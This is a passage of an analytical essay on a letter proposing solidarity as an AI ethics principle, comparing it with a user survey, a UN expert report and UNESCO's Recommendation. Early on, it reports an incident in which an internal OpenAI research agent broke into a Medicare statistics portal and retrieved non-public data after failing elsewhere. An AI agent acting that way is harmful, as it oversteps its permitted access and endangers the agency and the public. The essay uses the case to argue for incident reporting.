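The health procedure also depends on states reporting outbreaks promptly. In the preprint, Luengo-Oroz proposed something similar for AI, with international rules that would include a commitment to "notify" bias, attacks and unexpected behaviour in models used worldwide. In the printed letter, the commitment is only to "address" them, which a company could do by fixing a fault without telling anyone.

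A breach in Australia shows why the difference matters. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

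| Delay | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 | closer monitoring of agents |
| From the record to the email | at least 29 | a duty to notify, with a deadline |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 | a designated official to receive such notices |

A duty to notify would have shortened only the middle delay. With a three-day deadline, the email would have arrived by mid-August, still almost two months after the breach. The duty as worded in the preprint would not have applied, because it covers models "used at global scale" and this was an internal agent.

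An emergency declaration would have been disproportionate. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia needed early notice, and international help is no substitute for that. Incidents like this one also warn of worse ones, so a reporting system that covered only emergencies would miss its most useful information.

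Australia is moving towards such a duty on its own. The government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber security incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Companies that fear prosecution have a reason to keep quiet, so the protections matter as much as the penalties. None of this is law yet, and according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date.

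### Weighing a model against its carbon

The breach also bears on Luengo-Oroz's demand for foresight. He calls for an assessment before "developing and deploying" AI, but his fuller explanation mentions only new deployments. OpenAI's agent did its damage during the company's own research, before any public release, so an assessment at deployment would have come too late.

His main example of foresight is climate. He asks whether it is reasonable to emit tons of carbon dioxide to teach a machine to tell cats from dogs, and proposes that a model's expected benefits should at least exceed its carbon footprint. He cites Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, but gives none of their figures. Their best-known estimate was that an automated search for a better language model design had emitted 284 tonnes, about five times the lifetime emissions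 of an American car, including fuel. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later put the real figure for that search at about 3 tonnes, because the search had used a much smaller model than Strubell and colleagues assumed and had run in efficient data centres.

Comparing a model's benefits with its carbon emissions requires putting both in the same unit. At $200 of climate damage per tonne, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, even 284 tonnes does about $57,000 of damage. A model would pass if its developer expected it to be worth more than that. Hardly any commercial model would fail, though the cat and dog classifier might.

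Training is also only part of the footprint, and in the interview Luengo-Oroz included the emissions from operating a model. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant emits 0.03 grams, after counting the clean energy it buys. A billion such requests a day would emit 30 tonnes daily, exceeding Strubell's 284 tonnes within ten days. Yet each request does less than a thousandth of a cent of damage, so each would pass the test too. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their use would more than double by 2030.

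The test is also weak as a form of solidarity because it adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. A model that earns its owners $1 million and does $57,000 of damage to farmers in a drought passes easily, and the farmers receive nothing. Making companies pay for their emissions would do more if some of the money reached the people harmed. Luengo-Oroz later moved in this direction. At a 2022 meeting, he and four other Ashoka fellows discussed making it too expensive to run "dirty" data centres, according to Ashoka's *TECH FOR HUMAN AGENCY PRINCIPLES*. Invertia's column *La inteligencia artificial que subvencionamos todos* (2026) goes further and demands that data centres pay for all the costs they generate, including water and reinforcement of the grid. In the interview, Luengo-Oroz said that sustainability should be a core principle alongside solidarity, which suggests that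 the carbon test belongs under sustainability.

### Two proposed bans

Luengo-Oroz wants an agreed ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision, and perhaps a temporary ban on facial recognition. A temporary ban is easier to justify than a permanent one, but there has to be a way to end it. Evidence about a technology's effects is hard to collect if nobody may use it, so a government would have to permit limited trials or say in advance what would persuade it to lift the ban.

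The EU has adopted a partial and permanent version. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. It also forbids anyone to build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may still search recorded footage under certain conditions. The United States has no federal ban, but San Francisco and some other cities have restricted their own agencies' use of the technology since 2019.

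A weapons ban is harder to enforce, because a drone that needs a human's permission to fire and one that does not may differ only in their software, which an inspector cannot see from outside. A state that suspects its rivals of cheating then has a reason to cheat too. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue work on the subject, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the main negotiations, in Geneva, had not produced one by the end of 2025. They proceed by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement.

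## Later citations and UNESCO's Recommendation

Luengo-Oroz has no power to tax robots or declare emergencies, so his letter has practical effects only if other people take up its ideas. A later study of what users want from AI cites the letter only for the point that ethics guidelines neglect solidarity. A UN human rights expert, who also cites it, borrows his definition and two of his proposals. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has asked governments for several of the same things without citing him.

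### How users ranked solidarity

For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, researchers in Australia and Germany asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems. Each participant pictured one situation: getting a medical diagnosis, applying for a bank loan, or taking a course taught by AI. They chose between two systems eleven times, with each system offering four principles picked at random from the eleven that Jobin and colleagues had found in guidelines. Participants had to give up some principles to get others, so their choices reveal more than a questionnaire in which people can call everything important.

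Privacy ranked first, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Solidarity ranked last, in a statistical tie with sustainability. The researchers fixed solidarity's score at zero and measured the other principles against it, so the zero does not mean that users thought solidarity worthless. The gaps were modest. Based on the scores, participants choosing between two otherwise identical systems, one offering privacy and the other solidarity, would pick the private one roughly six times in ten.

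The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47% of the sample, had almost no preferences except a slight one for responsibility, which here meant that developers accept legal liability and protect whistle-blowers. Sustainability scored clearly higher than solidarity in each of the other three groups, so the tie in the overall result is due in large part to participants with weak preferences.

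But participants never saw Luengo-Oroz's definition of solidarity. The description they read covered a system designed to support social cohesion, respect for workers' rights, and a social safety net as a core principle. It did not mention sharing the wealth that AI creates. The nearest phrase, about fostering "socio-economic opportunity", was in the description of beneficence. Some participants may also have wondered how a program that reads scans could provide a safety net.

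They were also choosing as customers, and solidarity mostly benefits other people. A patient might choose the more private diagnostic tool and still vote for a tax to support the hospital staff that the tool replaces. That would be consistent, because one patient's choice of tool does nothing for the staff, while a tax makes everyone contribute.

The researchers conclude that it is appropriate for developers of health systems for Western users to give solidarity a lower priority. That makes sense for a company trying to attract users. Luengo-Oroz could draw the opposite lesson, that governments must require solidarity because customers won't reward it, but he would then have to give up his expectation that customers would push large companies to pay contributors. People may care more about royalties than about the features they were shown, but nothing in the study suggests that they do.

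### What a UN expert took from the letter

*Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (Bailliet, 2024) cites the letter three times. It was Bailliet's first report to the General Assembly as the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity. Independent experts investigate and advise, but states do not have to follow their advice.

She quotes Luengo-Oroz's example of fake videos of ethnic violence on election day when discussing how solidarity could help in emergencies. She also adopts his view that solidarity means sharing prosperity and burdens and preventing inequality, and she calls his idea of royalties an "academic proposal". She mistakenly writes of rewards for doctors who use a diagnostic model, whereas Luengo-Oroz wants to pay the doctors who trained it. Paying doctors to use the model would give them a reason to rely on it and leave those who trained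 it unpaid.

Bailliet ends with 27 recommendations, which she wants governments, companies, civil society and the UN to adopt within five years. They include no royalties, new taxes or other ways of redistributing AI's profits. She does ask for funding for such things as data literacy, grants that help people from poorer countries take part in consultations, and language models for all languages.

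She comes closer to the emergency proposal when she says that technology companies should prepare for disinformation campaigns that lead to violence, and should have rapid response teams with enough resources and authority to act on complaints. This would be faster than an international declaration, but the country in trouble would depend on a foreign company's judgement, and the company might have few staff who understood the language of the videos.

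Most of her recommendations concern participation. Her approach, which she calls "AI international solidarity by design", is that governments and companies should involve civil society in planning, choosing, designing and running AI systems. They should assess the effects on human rights before they collect data, and tell vulnerable people in plain language when AI will be used. In a discrimination dispute, the institution rather than the complainant would have to show how it used AI.

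If a city saved $10 million a year by automating its decisions about welfare benefits, Bailliet's recommendations would let claimants help design the system, withhold consent to its use, and appeal against its decisions. But they wouldn't entitle claimants, or the caseworkers who lost their jobs, to any of the savings. Luengo-Oroz's definition would entitle both groups to a share but wouldn't give them a say in whether the city should automate at all, so the two accounts would work better together than either does alone.

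Bailliet recognises that participation is not enough. Drawing on Rudschies, she writes that the fundamental issue is how to get technology companies to accept an obligation of solidarity and share risks as well as benefits. Some companies told her how they practise solidarity by design, and she lists fourteen of their measures, including diverse training data, regular audits, content moderation and work with fact-checkers. None of these measures requires a company to share its profits. Jobin and colleagues had found no company document that mentioned solidarity, and these answers suggest that companies accept the term as long as it means fairness and safety.

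### How the word entered UNESCO's text

Bailliet opens her report with a different source, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation sets out ethical standards and policies for states to apply voluntarily. An expert group wrote two earlier versions in 2020, and comparing the three shows when the word "solidarity" was added and what happened to it.

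UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (15 May 2020) does not use the word "solidarity". It does include a related value, "living in harmony", based on the idea that each person belongs to a greater whole and that harm to others diminishes that whole. Archbishop Desmond Tutu described ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, in almost the same words in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999).

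UNESCO consulted the public over the summer, and the experts revised their text. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, solidarity appears in four places:

- The preamble has a general call for global cooperation and solidarity.
- The passage on living in harmony now requires an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity".
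- Under fairness, the most technologically advanced countries have "an obligation of solidarity with the least advanced", so that all share in AI's benefits.
- The section on health asks states to maintain international solidarity against global health risks.

The bond is a relation between people, close to what many philosophers mean by solidarity. Because it is "uncalculated", it would be hard to base a royalty scheme on it. The obligation is closer to Luengo-Oroz's definition but narrower, because it holds between countries. A rich country could fulfil it by giving poorer countries access to its models while doing nothing for its own unemployed.

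The September draft went to governments for comment, and the final wording is weaker. The "obligation" of advanced countries became a "responsibility", but because the whole document is voluntary, this matters less than another change in the same paragraph. Fairness implied "sharing benefits of AI technologies" in the draft, whereas in the final text it implies making sure that the benefits are "available and accessible to all". A company that sells a cheap diagnostic tool in every country makes its benefits available, and perhaps accessible, without sharing any of the proceeds.

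Two other changes follow the same pattern. The September preamble said solidarity was needed partly so that national and commercial interests and economic competition would not be the only guides to AI strategy. The final preamble drops the reference to commercial interests and says solidarity is needed so that national strategies follow ethical principles. The experts had also wanted states to prevent monopolies in AI and to intervene where they existed. UNESCO now asks states to prevent the "abuse of dominant market positions". A company could therefore collect most of the proceeds from AI, as Luengo-Oroz feared, if it won its position fairly and did not abuse it.

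UNESCO mentions solidarity under the value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies and under the principle of fairness and non-discrimination, but does not list it as one of its four values or ten principles. Whether a survey of guidelines counts the Recommendation as including solidarity therefore depends on whether the surveyor goes by headings or searches for the word. By placing the duty to share under fairness, UNESCO in effect sides with those who think solidarity needs no separate principle.

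### The letter's proposals in the three versions

| Proposal in the letter | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nets | yes | yes | yes |
| New taxes | no | as an option | as an option |
| Royalties for training data | no | no | no |
| Open models and data | shared data | open public data and source code | open public data and source code |
| Attention to carbon footprint | yes | yes | yes |
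| International help in AI emergencies | no | no | no |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | no | no, but humans make life-and-death decisions | no, but humans make life-and-death decisions |
| Pause on facial recognition | no | no | no, but no AI for mass surveillance |

The Recommendation's passages on money are cautious. UNESCO wants states to explore safety nets for workers who cannot retrain, and mentions "new taxation forms" among several things their programmes could include. It also says states should ensure that the mass adoption of AI does not widen the gap between rich and poor, the closest it comes to Luengo-Oroz's central demand. But the main tool it names for this is enforceable rules on transparency. Such rules could show that the gap was growing, but a government would still need taxes or benefits to close it.

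The Recommendation's closest passage to royalties, which was in neither draft, asks states to assess how AI affects the owners of works used in training. It does not provide for payment, and it covers only owners of intellectual property, so it would not help a doctor who labelled images for a hospital that owns them.

The final text is further from the emergency proposal than the September draft was. In the draft, UNESCO asked states to ensure that AI systems do not produce and spread hate speech and disinformation, "particularly in times of elections". That is very close to Luengo-Oroz's example, but it includes no promise of help from other countries. The final version does not mention elections, and its main remedy for disinformation is to teach digital and media literacy. This may make people harder to fool over the years, but it is too slow to stop a riot that starts the same day.

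UNESCO goes further than Luengo-Oroz on foresight, however. It wants evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards justify using it. Without such evidence, it says, states should favour precaution, and nobody should use AI if the harm to the environment would be disproportionate. Almost any commercial model would pass Luengo-Oroz's carbon test, but under UNESCO's test a hospital could not justify buying a scheduling program that nobody had shown to work, however little electricity it used. UNESCO also counts research as part of a system's life cycle, so its call for monitoring covers unreleased systems, such as the agent that broke into Medicare's portal.

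The final text is also stricter about surveillance. Luengo-Oroz suggested a pause on facial recognition, while UNESCO rejects mass surveillance and social scoring by AI, with no time limit. UNESCO's rule would still allow facial recognition that is not used for mass surveillance, such as unlocking a phone.

### Did the letter influence UNESCO?

UNESCO does not cite the letter in any of the three versions. The final text has no footnotes or list of references, and it mentions treaties, declarations and UN documents but no journal articles, so the lack of a citation doesn't rule out that the letter influenced the Recommendation.

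The letter appeared early enough to have influenced UNESCO's text. It was published in October 2019, and the word "solidarity" entered the text between May and September 2020. In the same revision, the experts added Global Pulse, where Luengo-Oroz worked, to the initiatives they acknowledged in the preamble. The final preamble omits Global Pulse, but it also omits the EU, the OECD and the Montreal Declaration, which the experts had also named, so the removal of Global Pulse has no special significance.

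But UNESCO also consulted widely between the two drafts. It received more than 800 responses online, held regional meetings with over 500 participants, and had partners run workshops for about 500 more. The consultation produced over 50,000 comments. If people asked for solidarity in only one comment in a thousand, the experts would have read the request 50 times, perhaps from people who had never heard of Luengo-Oroz.

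The experts could also have taken the word from other sources. The consultation took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians constantly appealed to solidarity and the World Health Organization had named its international trial of treatments "Solidarity". The pandemic probably explains the passage on health better than a letter about AI does. In May, the experts had already mentioned the Montreal Declaration, which has a principle of solidarity. In the revision they also added a reference to UNESCO's own Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005, which has one article on solidarity and cooperation and another on sharing the benefits of research. Bailliet also points to a 2019 UNESCO report on AI that treats solidarity as part of a "knowledge society".

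The order in which the ideas entered UNESCO's text is also evidence against the letter being their source. The letter had been out for about six months when the experts finished their first version, which lacked solidarity, the principle Luengo-Oroz had used to connect his proposals, but already included safety nets and the carbon footprint. Both were common ideas in 2019, so their presence is weak evidence that anyone had read him. His proposals for training-data royalties and an AI emergency procedure were more unusual, so either would have been much stronger evidence, but UNESCO's text includes neither. A consultation comment that proposed one of the solidarity passages and cited the letter could still establish a connection.
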